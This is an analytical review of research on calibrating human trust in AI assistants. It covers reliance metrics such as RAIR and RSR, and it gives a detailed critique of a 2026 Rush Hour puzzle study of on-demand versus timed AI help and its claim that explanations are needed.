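# Calibrating trust in AI assistants: how explanation and the timing of help affect whether users see a reliable tool

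## Trust, reliance and how their fit to performance is measured

Trust calibration is the match between how much people trust an automated system and how well it performs. Engineers and psychologists began studying it in the 1970s and 1980s, when operators of aircraft, ships and process plants had to decide when to leave a machine in charge. Researchers have since applied the idea to AI systems that advise a user or act inside the user's task. Testing an assistant alone won't reveal whether people ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. A 2026 experiment with the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour led to the claim that people treat an assistant as a reliable instrument only if its help is both understandable and well timed. Testing such a claim requires separate terms for trust, use and effective use, because a user may trust an assistant without using it, or use it without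 using it well.

### Attitude and behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's most common definition of trust, the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Someone who checks every result of a calculator by hand has no need to trust it. Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, leaving the autopilot on or handing over a task.

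Lee and See connect trust and reliance with a chain from social psychology. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent action. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice from a source they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the advice is the best option available.

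Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads operators to stop monitoring or to let the machine's output bias their decisions. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. Then about ten of every eleven alarms are false. An operator who learns to ignore that alarm is responding sensibly to experience, and the blame belongs to whoever set the threshold without considering how rare the fault was.

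People can also trust automation too much, so raising trust is not always an improvement. Lee and See open with accidents caused by too much trust. Pilots did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit, the only one of these cases in which a redesign that raised trust would have helped.

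Trust should fit what a system can do, and Lee and See divide this fit into three parts. Calibration, in their narrow sense, is the correspondence between trust and capability. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust separates levels of capability; a user who feels much the same about a system that is right 60 per cent of the time and one that is right 95 per cent of the time has poor resolution. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions, as when a programmer trusts an assistant's syntax but doubts its security advice. All three are harder to maintain when an assistant intervenes repeatedly in a task, so for such an assistant calibrated trust has to mean trust that rises and falls with how well the system performs in each case.

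### Asking people

Because trust is an attitude, most researchers measure it with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use them. The most popular is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automation in general. Respondents rate twelve statements, such as "I am confident in the system", from 1 to 7. Seven of the statements are positive and five are negative, and many researchers reverse the scores for the negative ones and average all twelve.

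Scharowski and colleagues tested whether that average is meaningful for AI. Their 1,485 participants each watched two videos, one of an AI that worked and one of an AI that failed. The self-driving car either drove safely through a city or approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow for a pedestrian, and the chatbot either answered simple questions correctly or said the sky was brown. If all twelve items measure one attitude, a statistical model with a single underlying factor should fit the answers, but it fitted badly on every index. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted better and met two of the three criteria the researchers relied on, but its approximation error was 0.103, well above the target of less than 0.06.

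The trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70, so they are far from independent. The five distrust items are also the five negatively worded ones, so wording alone may account for part of the split. The participants also watched an AI but never used one. Whether trust and distrust are distinct attitudes remains open, but the split is a good reason to stop pooling the items, because a user who is both impressed by an assistant and wary of it can get the same average as one who has no strong feelings.

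Even a sound trust questionnaire does not measure reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed reported correlations between the two and found that the average across people was quite low. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people a colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell from 100 to 50. Participants' use of the aid followed its reliability, but their trust ratings did not differ between the groups. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 military aviators completed a simulated multitasking exercise. The type of subtask and the workload predicted how much they used the automation, but neither their general propensity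 to trust nor their trust after each trial did.

Seventeen people are too few to rule out a moderate link. A low correlation across people is also compatible with a stronger one within each person, since some people give higher ratings than others. Still, a trust score should not be treated as a record of what users did.

### Counting what people do

To observe reliance, researchers mostly use a two-step procedure taken from the study of human advice. The user answers, sees the advice, and answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this procedure.

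*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines the two simplest measures, agreement fraction and switch fraction. Agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. A user who already knew every answer would constantly agree with a good system without ever relying on it. Switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the system's answer. For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes weight of advice as the degree to which people shift towards the advice. Someone who starts at 100, reads advice of 140 and settles on 130 has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. None of the three measures takes into account whether moving towards the system's answer was a good idea.

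An older remedy is to score users on the correctness of the advice, as over-reliant when they end up with wrong advice and under-reliant when they turn down right advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that this cannot separate judgment from coincidence. A user who begins with a wrong answer, hears the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it counts as over-reliant, although the AI may have changed nothing. They therefore drop every case in which user and AI agree at the outset and define two rates on what remains. The first is relative AI reliance:

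$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{cases where the user began wrong, the AI was right, and the user switched}}{\text{all cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right}}$$

The second is relative self-reliance:

$$\text{RSR}=\frac{\text{cases where the user began right, the AI was wrong, and the user held firm}}{\text{all cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong}}$$

Suppose user A disagrees with an assistant on 40 yes-or-no questions. The assistant is right in 30 of those cases, and A switches to its answer in 24, a rate of 0.80. The assistant is wrong in the other 10, and A keeps their own answer in only 4, a rate of 0.40. A is over-relying on the assistant, accepting most of its bad advice as well as most of its good advice. A high average trust score for A could be mistaken for a good result.

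| User | Switched when the AI was right (of 30) | Held firm when the AI was wrong (of 10) | RAIR | RSR | Switch fraction | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| B | 27 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| C | 20 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

A and B switch equally often, but B is much better at judging when to switch. A and C are equally accurate, but A achieves this by accepting advice from an assistant that happens to be right three times out of four. Over-reliance can go unnoticed while the assistant performs well. If the assistant were right in only half of the disagreements and both users kept their habits, A's accuracy would drop to 0.60, while C's would rise slightly, to about 0.73.

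Some researchers prefer to measure the ability to tell good advice from bad with a single number. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023) uses d′, a measure from signal detection theory that compares how often users accept good advice with how often they accept bad advice, each on a standardised scale. A scores about 0.59 and C about 1.27. This number is useful for ranking users, but it doesn't show whether a user tends to accept or refuse advice, which a designer needs to know.

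In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and about half of them saw an explanation with the AI's advice. The first rate was 29.6 per cent without explanations and 38.9 per cent with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while the second barely changed. Mean trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 in one group and 4.40 in the other, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the difference in the first rate.

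Estimating the two rates precisely takes many cases of wrong advice. With ten cases, as for user A, a 95 per cent confidence interval around 0.40 runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.74. Schemmer and colleagues got enough wrong advice by choosing reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, although it was 86 per cent accurate in general. The advice their participants saw was therefore no better than a coin toss, so it is hard to call their reluctance to switch a fault, although it counts as one under the first rate. There is also no agreed level at which the rates are good enough. Schemmer and colleagues propose that reliance is appropriate when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, a standard their own participants did not meet.

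The rates have two further gaps that matter for assistants in particular. They exclude cases where the user and the AI initially agree, including those where the AI confirms a user's mistake. They also require a first answer from the user. When an assistant makes a move in the user's task instead of commenting on the user's own, there is no first answer to compare with, so an experimenter has to look at whether users accept the move, undo it or ask for another.

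### How trust moves with experience

Trust changes as people watch a system work, but not in proportion to its accuracy. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) asked 364 people to play either a military operator looking for security risks or a moderator protecting children on social media. Each saw an AI classify 14 images. In most conditions the AI made one mistake, always a false alarm. The researchers varied whether it was severe or mild and whether it came first, last or at a random point. A control group saw no mistake. At the end everyone rated their trust from 1 to 5.

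Every AI that made an error got 13 of 14 images right. Trust averaged 3.03 after severe errors and 3.27 after mild ones. The lowest score, 2.72, came after a severe error on the last image, compared with 3.35 after a mild error in the same place.

Trusting a tool less after a more severe error is not obviously miscalibration, because trust concerns a person's goals, and a mistake that could kill people should weigh more than a trivial one. The effect of timing is harder to defend, because an error on image 14 is no more informative than the same error on image 1 unless users had reason to think the classifier was deteriorating. The experiment cannot show how long the drop lasts, because participants who saw a late error rated their trust straight after it. The contrast between the military and social media settings is also weaker than Freel and colleagues suggest. They stress that the significant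 contrasts appeared only in the military setting, but their overall analysis found no significant effect of setting. Compared with no error, a late severe error lowered trust by 0.55 points in the social media setting and 0.85 in the military one.

An AI can also perform well without gaining users' trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser who sometimes missed an invalid choice. When an AI visibly caught the error, trust in the adviser still fell and trust in the AI did not rise, although every participant left with a valid schedule. Participants only watched the correction and mainly judged the adviser, so the result may not apply to people who work with an assistant directly. But it counts against the assumption that repeated correct interventions are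 enough to build trust.

### When there is no right answer to calibrate against

Every measure of appropriate reliance so far requires knowing the correct answer. Benk and Sokol base an objection to the whole approach on this requirement in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (October 2026). They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. A decision tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no shelter, slips on wet ground and injures their head. The usual scoring would count this as appropriate reliance on a trustworthy system, but it leaves out what mattered, including whether the hiker should have chosen a path at all before the fog cleared.

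Benk and Sokol argue that trust calibration assumes three things: someone knows which outputs are correct, the standard for judging the system stays fixed, and the decision's goals and options are already defined. The standard may not stay fixed, because an AI may change the user's beliefs and preferences. The three assumptions hold in what decision theorists call small worlds, where one can list the possible states and outcomes, but fail in large worlds, where people do not know all the options or even quite what they want. Benk and Sokol add that trusting an AI is a form of delegation, which is only one way of coping with uncertainty; others include following a rule and taking small steps. Experiments that offer a recommendation and two buttons only test whether people delegate. In their view, a mathematical treatment of reliance has the same problem, since it needs known utilities and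 an optimal benchmark, which are also small-world assumptions.

This criticism is right about measurement, and researchers have been slow to admit it. Nobody can compute the two switching rates for advice on whether to change careers. But the criticism goes too far when applied to the definition of calibration. Lee and See define calibration against a system's capabilities, without mentioning a correct answer for each decision, and they hold that trust matters most where a complete understanding is impractical. Their concept of functional specificity also covers much of the hiker's problem, since a hiker with well-calibrated trust would believe the tool about distance without treating its answer as a judgment about safety. It doesn't cover cases where the standard changes. If an assistant gradually changes what its user is trying to achieve, there may be no fixed capability left to match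 trust against, and the existing measures don't address this.

Benk and Sokol still accept calibration for well-defined problems, and the sliding-block puzzle in the experiment is very well defined. An AI agent that works for hours on a loosely worded request is much closer to the hiker's case.

Some researchers would rather judge the process of a decision than its outcome, but they don't yet offer a way to measure that process, and until they do, it is risky to stop comparing trust with actual performance. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) had no data on system performance and instead asked users whether their trust matched what the system could do. Users can be wrong about this, as the crew of the Royal Majesty would presumably have answered yes even after 23 hours off course.

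## The puzzle experiment behind the claim

The Rush Hour experiment dates from February 2026. Luo, its first author, lists it in *Publications* under that year's proceedings of the International Conference on Intelligent User Interfaces. The researchers wanted to know whether people solve puzzles better, and think better of an AI, when they ask for its help or when it starts by itself after a pause. Explanations were not part of the design. The researchers made the claim about them afterwards, when interpreting what some participants had written.

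### The puzzle and the three groups

Rush Hour is played on a six-by-six board with cars and trucks that each take up two or three squares. They move only forwards or backwards and cannot pass through one another. The player has to clear a path for the red car to exit on the right. *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems* used the same game to study human planning, because the game has a clear goal, divides naturally into subgoals and has a best solution that a computer can find.

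The researchers recruited 66 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups of 22. The control group had no AI. The Button group could press a button for help at any time and choose how many moves the AI should make. The Timer group set an idle time and a number of moves before each puzzle. If a Timer user did nothing for that long, the AI took over and made that many moves. Any action by the user reset the timer. Users in both AI groups could stop the help partway through.

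The AI was a search program that always played a shortest solution from the current board position. It moved the cars itself and did not explain its moves. Participants did not know how many moves a puzzle needed, so they had no easy way to check that it was making progress.

Everyone practised on two puzzles, solved two more without help to establish a baseline, and then worked through five test puzzles ranging from beginner to advanced. Each puzzle had a $3 budget. Each second cost one cent and each AI move cost five cents, so someone working alone had 300 seconds. Participants received a $4 fee plus a bonus equal to their average remaining budget across the seven baseline and test puzzles.

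These prices kept the AI from solving the whole puzzle itself. The hardest puzzle needed at least 55 moves, which would have cost $2.75 in fees and, at half a second or more per move, about 28 cents in time. The total would have been just over the budget. Whether an AI move was worth five cents depended on how quickly the user was progressing alone.

The Button and Timer versions differ in who starts the help and in whether deciding about it uses up the budget. The budget began to fall only when the puzzle appeared, so Timer users could think about their settings beforehand without losing any of it, while Button users lost some with every second they spent deciding whether to ask.

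### More precise moves, no more progress

The researchers scored each puzzle by how close the player came to solving it. If $O$ is the smallest number of moves that solves the puzzle from the start, $M$ the number of moves that user and AI actually made, and $R_{\min}$ the smallest number of remaining moves at any point along the way, then

$$\text{progress}=1-\frac{R_{\min}}{O},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{O-R_{\min}}{M}$$

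Someone who makes 20 moves on an 18-move puzzle and gets within 6 moves of the exit has a progress of 0.67 and a precision of 0.60. Moving away from the exit afterwards lowers precision but does not change progress.

Both AI groups were more precise than the control group, which is almost inevitable when a perfect solver makes some of the moves. But the three groups did not differ significantly in progress (p = 0.93, where researchers usually look for a value below 0.05). The Button group was ahead of the control group for much of the hardest puzzle, from about 40 to 250 seconds, but final progress over the five puzzles was similar. Help also cost money, and the control group finished with more of its budget than the Timer group (p = 0.049). It also finished with more than the Button group, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

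Neither AI group always used the solver. The Button group did not use it in 33 of their 110 puzzles, and in 34 of the Timer group's 109 recorded puzzles nobody paused long enough to trigger it. This is not good evidence of distrust, because using the solver carried a penalty, which some people would rather avoid. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, used a different logic puzzle, in which players put six objects in order and could give up points to learn the correct position of one object. The help was always right, although players did not know that, and about 33 of the 82 people who had access to it never asked. The average number of requests halved when the penalty rose from 0.1 to 0.18 points, though the difference was only marginally significant.

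### The ratings

After the last puzzle, the 44 people who had worked with the AI rated it from 1 to 7 on 18 statements, which the researchers grouped into five categories. Timer users gave higher average ratings in all five, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The researchers then repeated the comparisons, adjusting separately for how often the user had received help, how far they had got, and how much money they had left. The table gives the averages and the p-values for the difference between Button and Timer.

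| Rating | Button | Timer | p, unadjusted | p, adjusted for help used | p, adjusted for progress | p, adjusted for money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | 4.6 | 5.3 | 0.210 | 0.119 | 0.117 | 0.225 |
| Helpfulness and effectiveness | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.097 | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Quality and sufficiency of help | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.066 |
| Interpretability | 4.0 | 4.5 | not significant | 0.228 | 0.238 | 0.371 |
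| Teamwork | 4.1 | 4.8 | not significant | 0.075 | 0.129 | 0.210 |

Four of the fifteen adjusted comparisons have p-values below 0.05. The researchers' main conclusion, that the way help arrives shapes how people experience it, depends largely on those four, and none of them would remain significant after even a correction for examining five categories.

A worse problem is that the adjustment controls for help used, progress and money left, all of which the Button or Timer could have changed. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain why adjusting for such variables undoes the benefit of random assignment. They imagine a trial of a civics class meant to raise voter turnout, in which the analyst controls for political interest measured after the class. Students who still have little interest after taking the class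 are the hardest to win over, while the uninterested students who didn't take it include many whom the class would have won over. Comparing these two groups can make a useful class look harmful. The bias can go in either direction and be of any size. Montgomery and colleagues found this mistake in 35 of 75 experiments from three leading political science journals.

The same thing could happen with the puzzle ratings. A Button user who received help ten times asked for it each time, while a Timer user with the same count got it by pausing. Among users who received a lot of help, the Button group may therefore be mostly people who liked the AI from the start, and the Timer group mostly slow thinkers. Among those who received little, the Button group may include many sceptics. The published results don't show which imbalance is larger.

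Adjusting for a measure that predicts the ratings can also legitimately sharpen a comparison by removing some of the noise, which explains part of the change in the p-values but not all of it. The published averages and effect sizes imply that adjusting for help used widened the gap in helpfulness ratings from just under one point to at least 1.1. Because people who received more help gave higher ratings, the gap could widen only if Timer users had received less help on average. The adjusted figure therefore estimates how Timer users would have rated the AI had they received as much help as Button users, and random assignment does not guarantee that this estimate is accurate.

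A safer analysis would adjust only for what the researchers measured beforehand, such as people's experience with AI or their affinity for technology. The researchers checked both and found no association with the ratings. Adjusting for the baseline puzzles would be almost safe, but participants had already practised with their assigned version of the AI before solving them.

That leaves the unadjusted comparison, which is sound but has little statistical power, because the researchers chose group sizes to detect a large effect of about 0.9 standard deviations. For helpfulness, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in the Timer's favour runs from about −0.1 to 2.0 points, so the Timer may well have been the more popular version, and a larger experiment would be worth running. For interpretability, the interval runs from about −0.6 to 1.6, so "did not differ" is too strong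 a reading, since the data would also fit a gap of 1.5 points in the Timer's favour.

### Correct moves that looked random

Participants also answered open questions, and their comments about the AI were mostly favourable. They called it efficient and reliable, and several Timer users liked that it stepped in when they were stuck. But eight of the 44, five with the Button and three with the Timer, found its moves random or useless. One Button user wrote that it "just moved the blocks without providing the solution". Another complained that it mostly repeated moves they had already made.

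The researchers count five people who stressed the need for explanations, but they quote seven in the same passage, including one who "couldn't understand its logic" and one who could not always tell whether the AI was helping. The number therefore depends on what counts as asking for an explanation. A Button user suspected that the AI "would choose incorrect moves on purpose".

Users' distrust of a solver that never made a mistake could have come from the puzzle itself. Some Rush Hour solutions require moves that seem to take the board further from the goal, such as backing the red car away from the exit. Every AI move brought the solution exactly one step nearer, but the screen didn't show how many steps were left. The AI also made only about six moves at a time, while the two advanced puzzles needed 49 and 55. A user who paid 30 cents for six moves of a 49-move solution might see a few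 trucks move and the red car still in the same place.

Participants and the solver may also have approached the puzzle differently. The program searched forward through the possible moves, while some participants in the control group described working backwards from the red car, asking which vehicle had to go first. To someone planning that way, a move makes sense when it clears a blocker they have in mind, but a shortest solution may not touch that blocker for another twenty moves. *Explicability?* (2018) describes this mismatch for AI agents in general, where a plan that is best for the agent can look inferior to an observer who understands the task differently or has less computing power.

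The complaints may also have been reasonable. The AI's moves were correct in that they belonged to a shortest solution, but users had to continue from wherever it stopped. One Timer user asked for commentary on the moves "so you can pick up where it left off". A correct move that this person could not continue from was only part of the help they wanted.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) measured this difficulty in chess by pairing a strong engine with a weak one. A coin toss before each move decided which of them made it. The weak partner was a program trained to imitate human players at roughly the 20th percentile of skill. For the strong partner, the researchers tried Leela, a superhuman engine, and several engines designed to take the weak partner into account. One of these scored only 14 per cent against Leela in ordinary chess, but when each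 played with a weak partner, its team scored 66.5 per cent against Leela's. Leela's near-optimal moves had been leaving the weak player in positions it could not handle.

Hamade and colleagues define an action as interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. This definition does not require a verbal explanation, so an assistant could meet it by choosing slightly longer solutions that its user can finish. The puzzle experiment did not test this remedy. Hamade and colleagues' evidence, however, comes from engines playing with engines, which do not become suspicious of their partners.

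Participants in this experiment seem to have trusted particular features of the AI, as one would expect from Lee and See's idea of functional specificity. Their comments make it hard to divide them into those who trusted the AI and those who did not. The person who suspected deliberate errors also liked controlling the number of moves, and wanted the AI to notice by itself when they were struggling. A Timer user praised the choice of intervals but thought the moves "seemed pointless". The person who asked for commentary had also called the AI efficient.

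### From confusion to a requirement

The claim appears in the researchers' discussion of whether people see AI as a tool or a partner. They note that some participants found the AI confusing and distrusted it. They suggest this may be partly due to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people struggle to take back a task they have left to automation. They add that the lack of clear explanations "likely amplified user detachment" and outweighed the benefit of help at short intervals. They conclude that good timing alone does not make an AI a "reliable instrument" and that "interpretability is required in addition to timely intervention".

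The final sentence drops the word "likely", which nothing in the experiment justifies. No group received explanations, so the experiment can't show what explanations would have changed. The five or seven people who asked for them were predicting that they would help. They may be right, but people are not always good at predicting what will make them trust a machine, and the same participants also asked for a faster AI. One of them complained about the speed and the suspicious moves in the same sentence. Because the budget fell by a cent a second, slowness alone could have made people dislike the AI.

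The experiment did not measure detachment. The closest measure is the time users took to resume after the AI finished, which averaged 4.4 seconds with the Button and 5.3 with the Timer, again not a significant difference. Even a large difference would have been ambiguous. The researchers interpreted idle time as thinking, reasonably, since pauses cost money, so a long pause could equally well mean that the user was absorbed or lost.

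The researchers also did not vary how well timed the help was. No group received help at the wrong moments, and no group had intervals fixed at a short or a long value. In the data that bear on this, short intervals do not look especially beneficial. Help came after an average pause of 7.3 seconds in the Timer group and 4.7 in the Button group, and the Timer group gave the higher ratings. Responses to one of the 18 statements, "The AI helped me at the right time", would have been the most direct evidence, but the researchers report them only as part of an average with three other statements.

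The researchers could have begun testing the claim with the answers they already had. If people need to understand an assistant before they regard it as reliable, those who agreed with "I understood why the AI made its moves" should also have agreed with "The AI performed reliably". They don't report how the two answers were related. A strong correlation would not have proved the claim, since people who did well on the puzzles may have rated everything about the AI more favorably. Interpretability ratings were indeed higher among those who got further and those who received more help.

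Explanation is probably not literally "required" for people to treat an assistant as reliable. The Timer group rated an unexplained assistant at 5.3 out of 7 for competence and reliability, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around that average, from about 4.5 to 6.1, lies entirely above the midpoint of the scale. The Button group's average of 4.6 is less clearly above the midpoint, with an interval from about 3.8 to 5.4.

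Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) provide a second case in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*. They showed 30 people plans for a robot carrying balls between rooms. One planner was a conventional search program that always produced a shortest correct plan and gave no reasons. Participants rated their trust in it at 5.7 out of 7 after seeing a plan and 6.3 after learning that the plan was correct. They rated their trust in a language model whose plans were correct half the time at about 4. Adding explanations to the language model's plans did not raise trust significantly.

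Chen and colleagues' participants saw the whole plan written out step by step and then found out whether it worked, while the Rush Hour players saw a handful of moves from the middle of a solution and never learned whether those moves were good. This difference may matter more than explanation itself. People seem to need some way to tell that the help is working, which could be a stated reason, a preview of the remaining moves, or a count of how many are left. The puzzle researchers come close to this when they advise designers to show the intermediate goal of a sequence of moves.

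Researchers also cannot study calibration with an assistant that never errs, because the only mistake users can make is to trust it too little. In this experiment, any feature that made users more accepting, even a fluent but empty explanation, would have counted as an improvement. To test whether understandable help lets people tell good moves from bad ones, researchers would need an AI that sometimes makes bad moves.

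Without relying on the disputed statistics, the experiment establishes the narrower point that some users can believe an assistant moves at random even when it is right every time, acts only when they have asked for it or arranged for it in advance, and stops on command. Eight of the 44 people believed this, which is enough to show that it happens but far too few to say how often it would happen elsewhere.

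### Who preferred a tool

The researchers also write that many users saw the AI as an "intelligent, reliable instrument" and not as a partner. The main figure behind this is the 17 people who said they would want an AI to act as a tool, all of whom were in the control group and had never used the assistant.

This happened because the groups answered different questions after the puzzles. The control group answered hypothetical questions about an assistant they would like to have, including whether it should act "like a coach, a teammate, or a tool". The two AI groups answered questions about the assistant they had just used, such as what they liked, what they disliked and what it should do differently. Nobody asked them whether they saw it as a tool. The closest evidence from them is their ratings of statements about teamwork, such as that they and the AI had a shared goal. The average ratings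 of 4.1 and 4.8 give little sign that they rejected the idea of teamwork.

The question about explanations also went to the wrong group. The researchers asked the control participants whether an AI should explain a move or just show it, but they do not report the answers. The participants who had watched unexplained moves were not asked, yet five out of 44 raised the subject themselves, so the number who wanted explanations may have been a good deal higher.

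The control group's preferences are still informative as preferences about an imagined assistant. One participant wanted a tool to avoid the distraction of a teammate, and another did not want a machine yelling at them about their performance. A few preferred a coach who would make them better players. Whatever role they chose, they wanted to keep more than 80 per cent of the control over the moves. Fifteen of the 22 asked for small nudges or clues, often no more than a single move. The assistant in the other two groups made about six moves each time it stepped in, and more than 20 in the average puzzle in which anyone used it, so the control group had imagined a different tool from the one the researchers built.

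## How unexplained actions detach users from the task

The puzzle researchers attributed some of their participants' distrust to detachment, but they did not measure detachment. A detached user is no longer involved in the task and no longer understands it well enough to take over. Research on aircraft, cars and programming agents suggests how an unexplained action could have this effect. When the user can neither predict the AI's action nor tell what it was for, they feel less in control, follow events less closely and end up with an outdated picture of the task. If the AI then stops or makes a mistake, the user has to rebuild that picture before doing anything useful.

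*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reviews research on automation and proposes most of this chain as a hypothesis. It describes the mental processes behind the last steps as poorly understood. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. People who have only been watching a machine perform badly when they take over from it, and automation changes how much control people say they have. It is much less certain that feeling less in control causes the poor takeovers, and an explanation might help with one problem without helping with the other.

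### Automation surprise

Aviation researchers use the term "automation surprise" for cases where a machine does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. For example, an autopilot may level off earlier than the pilot expects because someone entered an altitude limit ten minutes before. The computer may be working perfectly. In studies of airline pilots in the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods traced most of the difficulties they saw to pilots losing track of which mode the flight computer was in, or not fully knowing how it worked. Pagliari and colleagues argue that advances in automation make the problem worse, because one automatic action sets off the next and the operator has to work out what started the sequence.

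Failing to predict an action is different from failing to interpret it. A programmer may not expect an agent to rename a function, but will understand why once they see that two functions had the same name. Rush Hour players knew when the solver would act, but some could not make sense of its moves even afterwards. A preview helps users predict an action, and a reason helps them interpret it. Neither helps a user who never notices the action, which is probably the most dangerous case because a surprised user at least looks at what happened.

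### Measuring the feeling of control

In psychology, the sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) separates a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling runs in the background while a person acts, and people mostly notice it when something goes wrong. The judgement comes afterwards, when they consider whether they caused an outcome. Researchers measure the judgement with rating scales and the feeling with intentional binding, a distortion in how people perceive time.

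Patrick Haggard and colleagues first reported the effect. A participant watches a rotating clock hand, presses a key and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later, then reports where the hand stood at the keypress or at the tone. People place the keypress slightly later and the tone slightly earlier than when either occurs alone, so the gap seems shorter than it was. The effect is absent when the movement is involuntary. Studies of automation often use a quicker version in which participants estimate the length of the gap. Researchers treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

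In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both kinds of measure in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, supervised a plane on a planned route until another aircraft got in the way. With the least automation, the participant chose a new heading, dialled it in with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it. At each higher level, the computer took over one more of these jobs, until the participant only watched. After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. After every nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

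With each job the computer took over, the estimated delays grew longer and the ratings of causation fell. The two measures correlated at −0.84 for the average participant. This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from only four points per person, and any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly. The drop in ratings is also partly accurate reporting, since people who only watch a manoeuvre have not caused it.

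Participants pressed the same button at the end whether they had chosen the heading themselves or left everything but the last step to the computer, but they judged the delay after the press to be longer when the computer had done the earlier work. There are several problems with taking this as evidence that they felt less in control. For participants who only watched, the delay began with a green light and a sound, not a keypress. At the shortest delay, 0.75 seconds, automation made no significant difference to the estimates. Berberian and colleagues suggest that binding operates within a time window that depends on the task, which is possible, but they proposed this after seeing the results. People also tend to underestimate time when they are busy, and someone who has just chosen and dialled in a heading has been busier than someone waiting to press a button.

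The experiment also provides little evidence about unexplained actions, because when the computer chose the heading, the display showed its choice and everyone knew the purpose was to avoid the other aircraft. Participants' sense of agency still fell, and they seem to have lost it because they were doing less, without understanding any less.

Other researchers have found similar drops using only ratings. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), people felt less in control as a robot took a larger share of the movement, and most of the change came in the middle of the range. In three experiments in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (Chen and Zhang, 2025), people rated their agency lower when there was more automation and higher when the system was more reliable.

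Help can also make people feel more in control. Pagliari and colleagues describe a game in which the computer ignored players' wrong commands. The players had less actual control than when every command counted, but when a delay made the game very difficult, they felt more in control, apparently because they were doing better. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) had people follow a moving target with a joystick. Participants' sense of agency rose with the amount of automation until the computer was doing about 90 per cent of the work, then fell even though performance kept improving. One explanation is that people could no longer credit themselves with the success.

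So an assistant that visibly helps may leave its user feeling in charge of work they barely influence. Pagliari and colleagues note that such illusions could keep operators engaged, but with an obvious ethical drawback. At best, the illusions both help and hinder calibrated trust, because users who feel in control have less reason to check whether they are.

Didion and colleagues studied a situation closer to asking an AI to do something. In their first experiment, participants pressed a key, the computer responded with a spoken command, and an outcome followed. The second experiment put the task into a game and also asked participants whether they had caused the outcome. People showed signs of agency over the computer's first action but not over the final outcome, though they judged that they had caused the outcome when it was meaningful and their instruction was specific. A person who gives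 an agent a vague instruction such as "sort out the database" may therefore have little sense of agency over the result and little belief that they caused it.

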